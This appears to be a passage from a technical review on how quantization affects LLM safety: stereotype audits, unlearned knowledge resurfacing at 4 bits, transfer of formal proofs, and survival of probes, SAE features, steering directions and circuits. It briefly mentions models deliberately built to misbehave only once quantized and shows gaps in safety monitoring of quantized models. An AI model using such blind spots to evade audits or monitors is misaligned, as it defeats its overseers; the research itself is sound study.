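The two most compressed Qwen versions only repeated the opening they were given in 26% and 53% of their answers. One judge labelled many of these repetitions as endorsements before Ferrara added a rule for such cases. Gemma and Bonsai continued past the opening and endorsed the stereotype more often, though the two judges disagreed about how much more often Gemma did so.

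This was hard to detect with short tests. Bonsai still refused 98.8% of directly harmful requests. Gemma's score on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of bias, rose from 98.7% to 100%, although its refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 5.7 percentage points. The bit counts in version names were also unreliable, since the "3-bit" versions used 4.01 and 4.31 bits per weight.

Smaller models may be more sensitive. Earlier work that Ferrara cites compared three models with roughly 4 to 7 billion parameters at five levels of precision. Rounding to 3 bits made the models give stereotypical answers to 6–21% of the BBQ questions they had previously answered without bias. At 4 bits, this happened on 2.5–5.6% of the questions, while perplexity rose by less than 3%. Both ranges count only changes towards bias, and Ferrara notes that changes towards and away from bias often cancel in the overall score.

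In an op-ed, *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (2026), Ferrara reported that compressed models passed the usual short tests but included unprompted stereotypes in about 24–27% of open-ended answers across eight languages. Because the rate was nearly the same at every level of compression, the result is better evidence that short tests miss stereotypes than that quantization causes them. Ferrara acknowledges that the evidence for a rise with compression is less certain and depends on the judge.

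This problem isn't limited to quantized models. *StereoTales* (2026) notes that Claude Opus scores 99.7% on BBQ, but that models with such scores may still express bias in open-ended writing.

### Removed knowledge that comes back

Unlearning methods try to make a model forget particular training data, such as private or copyrighted text, without retraining it from scratch. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that rounding a model's weights can undo this. With methods that also protect the model's other abilities, models at full precision kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. This rose to 83% after rounding to 4 bits.

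One test used the Harry Potter novels. Zhang and colleagues gave each model the start of a passage and scored how closely its continuation matched the book, with 100 as a perfect match. Gradient ascent trains the model to predict the books badly, and negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats them as examples of bad answers. Both methods also included a term that protected other knowledge, either by training on related text or by keeping the model's predictions on that text close to the original's:

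| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent, training on related text | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, matching predictions | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, training on related text | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO, matching predictions | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| Trained without the books | 14.3 | not tested | 13.6 |

Rounding to 8 bits changed little, but at 4 bits three of the four unlearned models recovered most of the text. The model trained without the books recovered nothing, so rounding reveals knowledge that unlearning had only suppressed. On a set of news articles, AWQ and GPTQ gave about the same results as round-to-nearest.

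Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how little unlearning changes the weights. Unlearning typically uses much smaller training steps than ordinary training, to avoid damaging the rest of the model. Suppose it moves a weight from 0.20 to 0.23. If the 4-bit levels are 0.1 apart, both values round to 0.2 and the change is lost. The 8-bit levels over the same range are 0.00625 apart, so 0.23 rounds to 0.23125 and the change survives.

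This is only part of the explanation, because some weights lie close to a rounding threshold. If the weights are spread evenly between levels and unlearning moves each of them by 1% of the distance between levels, about 99% round to the same level as before and the other 1% jump a whole level. The average change is the same as before rounding, but it comes from a few large jumps instead of many small moves. The theory explains why most of the rounded weights match the original's, but not fully why the few jumps fail to preserve the forgetting.

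Rounding could erase safety training in the same way if that training changed the weights only slightly. But erasure alone would make quantized models consistently refuse less, and Kaya's 4-bit Llama refused more.

All these failures were accidental, but Kaya notes that researchers have also deliberately made models that behave well at full precision and misbehave once quantized.

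## Does a proof about the original network hold for the quantized one?

A refusal test covers only the prompts that someone tried, but a formal proof can cover every input in a region. Most proofs about quantized networks concern the robustness of image classifiers. A classifier gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest one. It is robust at an image x with radius r if

class(x′) = class(x) for every image x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ r at every pixel i

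Each image in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels with 256 grey levels. A radius of 1 lets every pixel stay the same or become one level lighter or darker, which allows up to 3⁷⁸⁴ images. That number has 375 digits, so nobody can test them all.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove such a property. It is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove every true property. But most verifiers analyse an idealised network that computes with exact real numbers, while a network running on a computer rounds its numbers.

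*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives a small example. The exact value of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1, but 32-bit floating-point arithmetic gives 0, because the format can't represent 2²⁴ + 1. A verifier can therefore correctly prove that the exact result is at least 1 while the deployed program outputs 0. The result also depends on the order of the additions, so a proof about the deployed network would have to cover every order that the hardware might use.

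Szász and colleagues also built networks that behave differently depending on the precision or order of the arithmetic, and every verifier they tested missed the difference. They designed these networks to fail, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary networks fail. Integer arithmetic avoids the ordering problem as long as no number is too large for its format, but low-bit integer networks round much more coarsely.

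### The margin condition

A proof about the original network can still carry over if the original network's answer is clear enough. Let f_k(x) be the original network's score for class k, and g_k(x) the quantized network's score. Suppose that, throughout the region, the original network's top class c leads every other class j by at least m, and quantization moves every score by at most e. In the worst case, the top score falls by e and a rival's score rises by e:

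g_c(x) − g_j(x) ≥ (f_c(x) − e) − (f_j(x) + e) ≥ m − 2e

The answer therefore stays the same whenever m > 2e. With a margin of 1.0 and an e of 0.4, the top class still leads by at least 0.2. With an e of 0.6, the lower bound on its lead is −0.2, so the answer is not guaranteed to stay the same. Scores of 3.0 and 2.0 could become 2.4 and 2.6, which reverses the answer, or 2.4 and 1.4, which leaves the lead at 1.0.

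An ordinary robustness proof shows only that the margin m is above zero, so the verifier has to prove a minimum size for it. The bound e must also hold for every input in the region, so measuring the error on a sample isn't enough. The largest error in the sample shows only that e must be at least that large.

*QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) gives a way to prove such a bound by tracking the difference between the networks from layer to layer. Calculating the range of each network's output separately and subtracting usually gives a bound that is far too loose. If the original score lies between 2 and 5 and the quantized score between 2.1 and 5.1, subtraction allows a difference of up to 3.1, even if the two scores never differ by more than 0.1. If the layer-by-layer bound is also too loose, QEBVerif describes both networks as a system of linear constraints in which some variables must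 be whole numbers, and a solver either proves the required bound or finds an input that violates it.

Zhang, Song and Sun tested this on digit classifiers and aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 310 to 4,890 neurons, quantized to 4 to 10 bits. For the classifiers, they bounded only the change in the predicted class's score. The margin condition needs a bound for every class, because another class's score can rise above the predicted class's score even if the predicted class's score doesn't change. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) is later work on error bounds.

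### Do more bits always help?

Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, measured how often robustness carries over. They trained an 890-neuron digit classifier, rounded it to between 6 and 10 bits, and checked the original and every rounded version with complete verifiers. The table covers the 244 digits for which every check finished, with a radius of 1 or 2:

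| Version | Correct without an attack | Robust | Only the original is robust | Only the quantized version is robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.7% | 91.4% | – | – |
| 10 bits | 95.5% | 91.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 9 bits | 94.3% | 91.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 8 bits | 92.2% | 88.9% | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 7 bits | 91.8% | 86.5% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| 6 bits | 73.4% | 69.7% | 25.0% | 3.3% |

At 6 bits, a proof about the original network did not hold for the quantized one on a quarter of the digits. Much of this was an ordinary loss of accuracy, since the 6-bit network misclassified 26.6% of the digits without any attack. At 7 bits, accuracy was 2.9 points below the original's, but the network had lost robustness on 6.6% of the digits. The 9-bit and 10-bit versions each lost robustness on one digit and gained it on another, so they were robust on as many digits as the original.

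More bits helped on average, but some digits were robust at 7 bits and open to attack at 9 and 10. This can happen because rounding to a coarser grid sometimes keeps a value on the right side of a decision threshold when rounding to a finer one moves it across. For example, 5/16 rounds to 1/2 with one fractional bit, 1/4 with two and 3/8 with three. If a network raises an alarm whenever this value exceeds 0.3, the exact network and the versions with one and three bits raise it, but the version with two bits doesn't.

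Giacobbe and colleagues also checked a network that predicts students' mathematics scores from 0 to 100. They calculated that its predictions for two students who were identical except for gender could differ by up to 15 points at 10 bits and 22 points at 6 bits. The average test error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 points, so an accuracy test would have missed the change.

How a network is quantized also matters. Li, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness*, attacked a small image classifier that had been trained to resist attacks. It classified 46.43% of the attacked images correctly at full precision and 47.84% after 4-bit post-training quantization. After 4-bit quantization-aware training on ordinary images, it classified only 0.10% correctly. The extra training caused this drop, not the rounding, because the same training at full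 precision reduced the figure to zero. When the quantization-aware training included attacked images, the figure was 48.48%. These results come from attacks, not proofs, so a stronger attack could lower these figures.

### Verifying the quantized network directly

Instead of transferring a proof, one can verify the integer network itself. Giacobbe and colleagues translated every operation on bits into a logical formula and gave it to a solver. This method is exact but slow, and the median time per digit rose from 18 minutes at 6 bits to almost 9 hours at 10 bits. In *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) simplified the formulas and made the method up to 1,000 times faster. On a 6-bit network with 52,650 parameters, they settled every case at radius 1 but only 55.7% at radius 4.

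Integer programming replaces the formulas with linear constraints on whole numbers. For example, a whole number y is the rounded value of z if

y − 0.5 ≤ z < y + 0.5

If z is 2.3, only y = 2 fits. The verifier writes such constraints for every neuron, limits each pixel to its allowed range, and adds the condition that a wrong class gets the highest score. Any solution is a successful attack, and if there is no solution, the network is robust. *QVIP* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced this approach for quantized networks and tested it on networks with 858 to 894 neurons. The approach was about 100 times faster than the method of Henzinger and colleagues.

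Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, modelled the rounding scheme that PyTorch, a common machine learning library, actually uses. To save time, their tool also searches for attacks by gradient descent and calculates rough bounds on each neuron. The table shows its results on 100 digits, with a limit of 30 minutes for each:

| Hidden layers | Radius | Proved robust | Attack found | Undecided |
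|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 100 neurons | 4 | 96% | 2% | 0% |
| One of 100 neurons | 16 | 33% | 57% | 8% |
| Two of 512 neurons | 4 | 88% | 1% | 11% |
| Two of 512 neurons | 8 | 16% | 2% | 82% |
| Two of 512 neurons | 16 | 0% | 22% | 78% |

The larger network has about 670,000 parameters. Doubling the radius from 4 to 8 was enough to leave most of its cases undecided.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

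Interval bound propagation takes much less computation. It replaces each pixel with a range and calculates the range of every neuron in turn. If a is between 1 and 2 and b is between 0 and 1, then 2a − b is between 1 and 4. Rounding both ends of a range gives valid bounds on the rounded value, because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. The network is robust if the lowest possible score of the right class is above the highest possible score of every other class.

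The ranges are often too wide because the method ignores how values vary together. If a is between 0 and 1, it puts a − a between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022), in *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*, therefore trained networks to have narrow ranges by including the ranges in the loss during quantization-aware training. If the ranges still don't settle a case after training, the verifier searches for an attack and then splits the region in two. A quantized image has finitely many possible values, so this procedure always reaches an answer in principle, though it may take too long to be practical.

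With 8 bits and 20 seconds per image, Lechner and colleagues obtained these results:

| Data | Accuracy | Proved correct at radius 1 | Proved correct at radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) | 86.3% | 80.0% | 59.8% |

Most of the improvement came from the training. On Fashion-MNIST at radius 4, splitting the regions only reduced the share of undecided images from 19.23% to 18.51%.

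The method failed on CIFAR-10. One network reached 83.1% accuracy but had no provable robustness at either radius. Another was provably correct on 22.4% of the images at radius 4, but its ordinary accuracy was 30.0%. Lechner and colleagues found that the ranges became so wide during training that they hit the ends of the quantization grid, where the gradient is zero and learning stops.

### Is verification harder after quantization?

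Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for exact real-valued networks with the usual nonlinear units and linear conditions on inputs and outputs. A counterexample can be written in a form that is quick to check, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case.

Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying quantized networks can be PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, and researchers believe that its hardest problems are harder than NP-complete ones. The proof relies on two assumptions:

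- The condition on the outputs uses bit-vector logic, which can compare and combine individual bits. Ordinary robustness doesn't need this.
- The number of bits is written in binary. The number 1,000,000 takes only 20 binary digits to write, but it can specify arithmetic on numbers a million bits long. A short problem description can therefore stand for an enormous calculation.

Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, showed that verification remains NP-complete when the precision is fixed, even with bit-vector conditions. The PSPACE result therefore doesn't show that checking the robustness of an ordinary 8-bit classifier is harder in principle than checking the original. It may still be harder in practice. Huang and colleagues compared four networks with their quantized versions and found more undecided cases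 for the quantized ones.

### When the proof belongs to the noisy version

Randomized smoothing reverses the usual situation, because the proof applies to a noisy classifier and fails when someone removes the noise. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs a base network on all of them and returns the most common answer. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the base network gives the top answer with probability p above one half, the smoothed answer can't change within a distance of

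R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and the distance is the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixels. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.64.

This guarantee does not apply to the base network without noise. Suppose the input is a single number, and the base network outputs "dog" between −0.01 and 0.01 and "cat" everywhere else. Adding noise with σ = 0.5 to an input of 0 gives a number in the "dog" interval 1.6% of the time, so the smoothed classifier outputs "cat", with a guaranteed radius of about 1.07. Without noise, the base network outputs "dog" at 0. A developer who removed the noise to save computation would lose the guarantee.

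Quantizing the base network can also change p, so the developer has to estimate p again using the quantized network. Lechner and colleagues note that IntRS, an earlier method that applies smoothing to quantized networks, gives a statistical guarantee instead of a formal proof. Because p is estimated from a finite number of samples, there is a small chance that the stated radius is too large.

### The distance to language models

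These methods are far from covering language models. A model with 3 billion parameters is more than 4,000 times as large as the 670,000-parameter classifier that Huang and colleagues could mostly verify only at the smallest radius they tested. Transformers are also harder to handle because they multiply activations by one another, which linear constraints can't express directly, whereas these classifiers mostly add up inputs with fixed weights.

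The margin condition would also be hard to use. If a model's top two tokens are 0.1 logits apart, the condition requires quantization to move each logit by less than 0.05, for every prompt in the region. In a long answer, the top two tokens are closer than that at many positions. A proof about a floating-point model would also have to cover the model's floating-point arithmetic, which is the subject of *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026).

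Even with a fast enough verifier, someone would still have to define the property to prove. Unlike a change of one grey level, "every way of asking for help with a crime" has no exact meaning. A proof could cover a fixed list of word substitutions, but a user could rephrase the request in a way that isn't on the list.

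## Do interpretations of the original network hold for the quantized one?

Interpretability researchers usually study a model at full precision. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a request is harmful, from the model's activations. A steering direction is a vector that changes the model's behaviour when added to the activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) represents the activations with a few active features out of many thousands. Attribution methods identify the parts of an input that influenced the output. A circuit is a set of model components that carries out a task.

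After quantization, any of these findings can fail for different reasons:

- The direction or feature may no longer exist in the activations.
- It may exist, but a tool built on the original model may misread it.
- The tool may read it correctly, but it may no longer affect behaviour as it did.

Suppose a probe's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, averaging 2 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, and the probe flags requests that score above 1. It misses 2.3% of the harmful requests. If rounding lowers every score by 0.5, the two groups are as far apart as before, but the probe now misses 16%. Moving the threshold to 0.5 restores the 2.3% miss rate, so rounding did not remove the information the probe uses. These miss rates don't measure whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

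### One autoencoder, two models

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder:

features = σ(W x + b), reconstruction = V × features + c

Here x is the activations at one layer; W, b, V and c are trained parameters; and σ sets weak values to zero. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) took SAEs trained on two full-precision models and applied them, unchanged, to the original and quantized versions of each model on the same tokens. Duan then calculated the correlation between each feature's values in the two versions. Features with a correlation above 0.9 were classed as surviving, those between 0.5 and 0.9 as degraded, and those below 0.5 as damaged. The analysis included only features active on more than 0.1% of tokens, which left 5,688 in Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter model, and 7,144 in Gemma-2-2B.

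| Bits | Pythia: change in perplexity | Pythia: survived | Pythia: damaged | Gemma: change in perplexity | Gemma: survived | Gemma: damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +1.0% | 98.3% | 0% | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0% |
| 7 | +2.3% | 86.3% | 0% | −5.6% | 81.3% | 0% |
| 6 | +14.7% | 62.4% | 1.0% | +4.0% | 51.3% | 0% |
| 5 | +71.2% | 38.0% | 12.6% | +17.7% | 27.7% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +371.1% | 14.5% | 37.7% | +46.1% | 12.4% | 54.7% |

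At 7 bits, Gemma predicted text better than the original even though 18.7% of its features had degraded. The improvement appeared in all five random text samples Duan tried. It may partly reflect an unusual baseline, because the original Gemma had a perplexity of 458.5, compared with 67.8 for the far smaller Pythia. Duan had cut the text into short blocks, which gave the model less context. With longer context, the original Gemma's perplexity was 46.4, still high for a model of its size, and both the 7-bit and 6-bit versions had lower perplexity. A better test setup might remove the improvement, but perplexity would still be a poor guide to whether features survive. At 6 bits, it changed by only 3 to 4% in either direction, while almost half the features fell below the survival threshold.

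Those features were blurred, not destroyed. If rounding simply added independent noise to a feature, the correlation would be

1 / √(1 + k²)

where k is the standard deviation of the noise divided by that of the feature. The correlation falls to 0.9 when k is 0.48 and to 0.5 when k is 1.73. A degraded feature therefore still carries information about the original one, but someone who reads it as the same feature will sometimes be wrong.

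The formula also suggests that strong features should survive more often, since the same amount of noise gives them a smaller k. Duan found this pattern at 6 bits. In the quarter of features with the lowest peak activation, 13% survived in Pythia and 5% in Gemma, compared with 96% and 92% in the quarter with the highest. Given one feature that survived and one that didn't, a simple model using four statistics from the original network could identify the survivor 92% of the time for Pythia and 97% for Gemma. Rare features were no more fragile than common ones after adjusting for the other statistics. A developer could therefore use these statistics to identify the features most at risk before quantizing the network.

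Pruning damaged largely the same features as 6-bit rounding. Duan set the smallest 16–18% of the weights to zero, which raised perplexity about as much as the rounding did. Of the features that failed under at least one method, 86% in Pythia and 79% in Gemma failed under both. If the methods had damaged features independently, the overlaps would have been about 24% and 37%. Weak features seem to be vulnerable to any disturbance of the weights.

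### What the survival rates leave open

Duan used simple rounding with one scale for all the weights that feed each output, a cruder method than GPTQ, AWQ or the GGUF formats. Good 4-bit versions of a model don't usually raise perplexity by 46%, let alone 371%, so the 4-bit survival rates of 12–15% are not estimates of how many features would survive those methods. At 8 bits, where even simple rounding is accurate, nearly all the features survived.

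The survival rate also depends on the threshold and the layer. At layer 4 of Pythia rounded to 6 bits, 80.1% of the features survived with a threshold of 0.8, 62.4% with 0.9 and 44.4% with 0.95. At layer 2 of the same model, 99.95% survived, probably in part because fewer rounding errors had built up by then.

A low correlation can also come from the SAE. Gemma's SAE sets a feature to zero whenever its input is below a threshold. If the threshold is 1, a shift from 1.05 to 0.95 switches the feature off, even though the activations have hardly changed. A high correlation can be misleading too, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. A feature that fires at exactly half its former strength has a correlation of 1 and counts as having survived, but an alarm set at 60% of the feature's former peak would never go off.

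Correlation also doesn't measure how much a feature matters to the model. Duan cites a pruning study by Borobia and colleagues, in which a feature's survival didn't necessarily predict the effect of removing it. Duan didn't test whether the degraded features affected the output.

An earlier study of SAE transfer had more encouraging results. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) removed half the weights in the main layers of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, then compared the original SAEs with new ones trained on the pruned models. The original SAEs did about as well as the new ones. One score measures how well a model's predictions hold up when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations, where 1 is perfect. At one point in Gemma's layer 12, the original SAE scored 0.852 and the new one 0.824.

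Gupte and colleagues tested only pruning, but pruning and rounding damage similar features, so their result should be relevant to quantization. It doesn't contradict Duan's result, because most of Duan's measures concern the SAE as a whole. Suppose an activation consists of two perpendicular features with strengths of 10 and 1. Losing the weaker one removes only about 1% of the squared length, so the reconstruction barely changes. In GPT-2, Gupte and colleagues could delete up to 90% of the SAE's own weights, and reconstruction error rose only slightly at two of the three places they tested. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that any particular feature still works, especially one with low strength.

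Blurring might also matter more when a task needs many features at once. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) found that heavily quantized small models could still write rare words that they could no longer define, and suggests that combinations of features fail before single features do. If a definition needs ten features and each is independently usable 95% of the time, all ten are usable together about 60% of the time. The study didn't look inside the models, so this explanation is still a hypothesis.

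### Steering directions and probes

Steering directions have held up better than individual SAE features. Researchers usually find a steering direction by subtracting the average activations on one set of examples from the average on a contrasting set. *Steering Under Compression* (Bhandari and Wade, 2026) used this method to find directions for text sentiment and reasoning length separately in the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The 4-bit versions used NF4, a format whose levels suit normally distributed weights. Cosine similarity with the 16-bit directions was 0.989 to 0.998 at 8 bits and 0.945 to 0.990 at 4 bits. A similarity of 0.945 corresponds to an angle of about 19°, while unrelated directions are typically about 90° apart.

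The directions could also still steer sentiment, and shifting it as far as in the original took between 0.74 and 1.12 times the original strength. Steering usually makes a model somewhat worse at other tasks, and quantization didn't clearly add to this harm. On school mathematics problems, the average loss of accuracy from steering was 1.0 point smaller at 8 bits than at 16 bits (90% interval from 2.6 smaller to 0.7 larger). At 4 bits the interval was too wide to tell whether the loss grew or shrank. For Mistral-7B, quantization itself was the bigger problem, lowering accuracy from 54.5% to 36.5% at 4 bits before any steering.

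Bhandari and Wade extracted a new direction from every version, so they didn't test whether the original one can be reused. Makarov (2026) tested this in *One Vector or Many?* by steering Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B to be less toxic. Rounding to NF4 changed the difference between the toxic and non-toxic averages by about 11–13% of its length. Even so, the 4-bit models' toxicity did not differ significantly between reusing the original direction and fitting a new one.

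The same was true of a more elaborate method, which pushes each token in a direction that depends on which cluster of activations it is near. At the highest strength tested with both versions, it removed 88–92% of the toxicity, whether Makarov fitted it on the original or the quantized model. Based on the 95% intervals, reusing the version fitted on the original model added at most 14% of the toxicity that remained after ordinary steering.

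Gemma-2-2B is also the model in which Duan saw half the features degrade at 6 bits. One likely reason the results differ is that a steering direction averages over many examples, so many of the errors in single activations cancel. Steering at a strength of 3 also pushes each activation by three times the difference between the two averages, which can easily outweigh the rounding errors, whereas a probe has to detect the much smaller differences that occur naturally.

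Quantization changes the activations that a probe reads. In *DiFR* (2025), a method that compares compressed activations needed roughly four tokens to detect that Qwen3-30B-A3B was running at 4 bits. But a detectable change in the activations may not push a probe's score across its threshold. Anyone who uses probes to monitor a deployed model needs to know how many misses and false alarms a safety probe trained on the original model produces on the quantized one when its threshold is kept fixed, and none of these studies measures this.

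### The direction stays and the behaviour changes

A perfectly reliable probe could still mislead if the model no longer acted on what the probe detects. Masud and Shefa (2026) studied this in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, using a harmless preference. They told one copy of Qwen2.5-7B to love pandas and had it write lists of numbers, then fine-tuned other copies on the lists. Although the lists never mentioned pandas, the fine-tuned copies started naming the panda as their favourite animal, an effect known as subliminal learning. They also trained two control models on lists written by an ordinary copy, and two more models on text that openly mentioned pandas.

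Masud and Shefa then quantized all the models with NF4 and with half-quadratic quantization (HQQ), another method that needs no calibration data. The table shows the probability of answering "panda", with two training runs for each type of fine-tuned model:

| Version | Controls (average) | Trained on numbers | Trained on panda text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 17.3% | 53.1%, 55.8% | 50.8%, 51.2% |
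| HQQ, 8 bits | 17.1% | 56.5%, 56.9% | 51.6%, 52.1% |
| HQQ, 4 bits | 16.9% | 60.9%, 66.9% | 50.0%, 51.6% |
| NF4, 4 bits | 18.1% | 27.9%, 29.5% | 53.0%, 51.3% |

The two 4-bit methods moved the hidden preference in opposite directions, although their rounding errors differed in size by only about 4%. As in Kaya's experiments on refusals, the arrangement of the errors mattered. When Masud and Shefa shuffled HQQ's errors within small groups of weights, the preference ranged from 0.22 to 1.58 times its original strength, measured against the controls.

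The models' internals had changed much less. Both methods kept over 99% of the weight change from fine-tuning, measured along its original direction. Fine-tuning had also added a direction to the activations at layer 14. After 4-bit HQQ quantization, this direction had a cosine similarity of roughly 0.9 with the original and kept over 93% of its strength. Random noise of the same size preserved the direction about as well, but it lowered the panda probability by 1 to 22 points, whereas HQQ raised it by up to 16.

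A direction affects the answer only through the layers that come after it, and rounding changes those layers too. The fall from about 55% to 29% under NF4 is a shift of only 1.1 in log-odds. Masud and Shefa found direct evidence that later layers matter. When they rounded only the output layer to 3 bits, the preference fell to 41–42%, even though fine-tuning had never changed that layer. The base model's panda probability stayed at about 17%.

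Masud and Shefa didn't measure the activation direction under NF4, where the preference fell most, so the strongest evidence that the direction persists comes from HQQ and random noise. They also tested only one preference in one model. The preference that came from open panda text was about five times more stable across the quantized versions, which could be because the model learned it openly or because the training changed the weights by a different amount. Still, the direction's persistence fits Kadadekar's finding that the refusal direction hardly changed in models that refused much less often.

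### The circuit changes and the behaviour stays

The reverse can also happen, because other parts of a network can make up for damage to a circuit. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) tested this with sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. The model should continue with "Mary". It relies on retrieval heads, parts of the network that find the right name earlier in the text and raise its logit. Other parts, called copy-suppression heads, lower it.

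In Pythia-410M, Gupta and colleagues rounded the attention weights of the ten most important retrieval heads to 4 bits and left everything else alone. They split the effect on the correct name's lead over the wrong one into exact parts:

fall in the lead = lost contribution − reduced suppression − extra help from other parts − change in normalisation

The retrieval heads' contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the lead fell by only 0.54 because the other three terms offset the other 1.16. Testing only the output would therefore miss about two thirds of the damage to the heads, and a prediction based only on the heads would be about three times the actual effect. The original circuit might still contain the right parts, if the search for it was sound, but those parts no longer contribute the same share of the lead.

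Larger models compensated less. When Gupta and colleagues switched off enough retrieval heads to remove 0.5 logits, the 410-million-parameter model recovered completely, but a 12-billion-parameter model still lost 0.38. They saw the same trend when they quantized the heads instead. The rounding in the Pythia-410M test was deliberately poor, so the size of the damage isn't typical of a real 4-bit model.

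### Attribution maps and self-explanations

Attribution methods don't depend on a fixed feature or direction, so one can simply run them again on the quantized network and see whether the explanation changes. Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, did this for five image classifiers, which had to tell pizza from steak and motorbikes from bicycles. Grad-CAM uses gradients in a late layer to mark the regions that support a class. LIME alters parts of the image many times and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the output. The table shows the average correlation between the explanations of the original and the quantized network:

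| Network | Grad-CAM, 8 bits | Grad-CAM, 4 bits | LIME, 8 bits | LIME, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.977 | 0.975 | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| VGG19 | 0.982 | 0.958 | 0.963 | 0.831 |
| ResNet18 | 0.878 | 0.715 | 0.825 | 0.556 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.811 | 0.748 | 0.384 | 0.284 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.670 | 0.593 | 0.228 | 0.109 |

The choice of network affected the explanations more than the number of bits did. DenseNet161's explanations were almost the same at 4 bits, while EfficientNet-B0's LIME explanations had little in common with the originals even at 8 bits, where its accuracy was still competitive. Some of the difference may come from LIME, which alters the input at random and can therefore give different explanations for the same network. DenseNet161's scores show that this variation can be small, but it may be larger for other networks.

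An attribution method can also stop working properly on a quantized network. In *Gradient-Based Interpretability Methods and Binarized Neural Networks* (2021), Grad-CAM gave sensible maps for most full-precision networks but for very few networks with 1-bit weights. Grad-CAM normally discards negative values. When the researchers kept those values and inverted the map, some of the 1-bit networks produced maps closer to those of the full-precision networks. These 1-bit networks may have been using reasonable evidence that standard Grad-CAM couldn't show.

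Language models can also explain their answers in words. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) compared the explanations given by six models, ranging from 7 to 72 billion parameters, with those given by their 4-bit and 8-bit versions. Average quality fell by up to 4.4%, and average faithfulness, meaning how well the explanation reflects what led to the answer, fell by up to 3.9%. In a study with 48 people, ratings of trustworthiness and coherence fell by up to 8.5%.

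These averages include one severe failure. A common test of faithfulness adds a bias towards some answer to the prompt and checks whether the explanation reflects it. On one set of questions, Qwen2.5-14B passed 90.0% of the time at full precision, 93.0% with AWQ and 41.8% with 4-bit GPTQ. The GPTQ version did about as badly on two other sets. Its explanations were nearly as similar to human-written ones as the original's, so a check of their quality would have missed the problem. A second measure of faithfulness, which compares the parts of the input that influenced the answer with those that influenced the explanation, rose from 0.819 to 0.895.

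## What happens to an explanation when its own soft parts are made hard?

An explanation can fail even if nobody changes the model. Many interpretability methods use gradient descent to find an explanation, so the explanation also has a training form and a final form. For example, circuit searches with soft masks end by rounding each mask to 0 or 1. If the soft circuit reproduces the model's behaviour but the rounded one doesn't, the published circuit is wrong.

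### Circuits learned as soft masks

In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, the component at the end of a connection, or edge, with mask z receives

z × clean activation + (1 − z) × corrupted activation

The clean activation comes from the original prompt, and the corrupted one from a slightly altered prompt, such as one with different names. With a mask of 0.6, the component receives a blend of the two that neither prompt would produce.

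During training the masks are random draws from the hard-concrete distribution:

s = σ(⅔ × log(u / (1 − u)) + log α)

z = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1))

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and log α is the trainable parameter. The second line stretches s to the range from −0.1 to 1.1, then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, so some masks are exactly 0 or 1. If log α is 0, u = 0.9 gives a mask of 0.87 and u = 0.98 gives a mask of 1. Only about 5% of draws are exactly 0 or 1 at this setting, so whether to keep the edge is still undecided. If log α is 5, 98% of draws are exactly 1, and rounding the mask changes very little.

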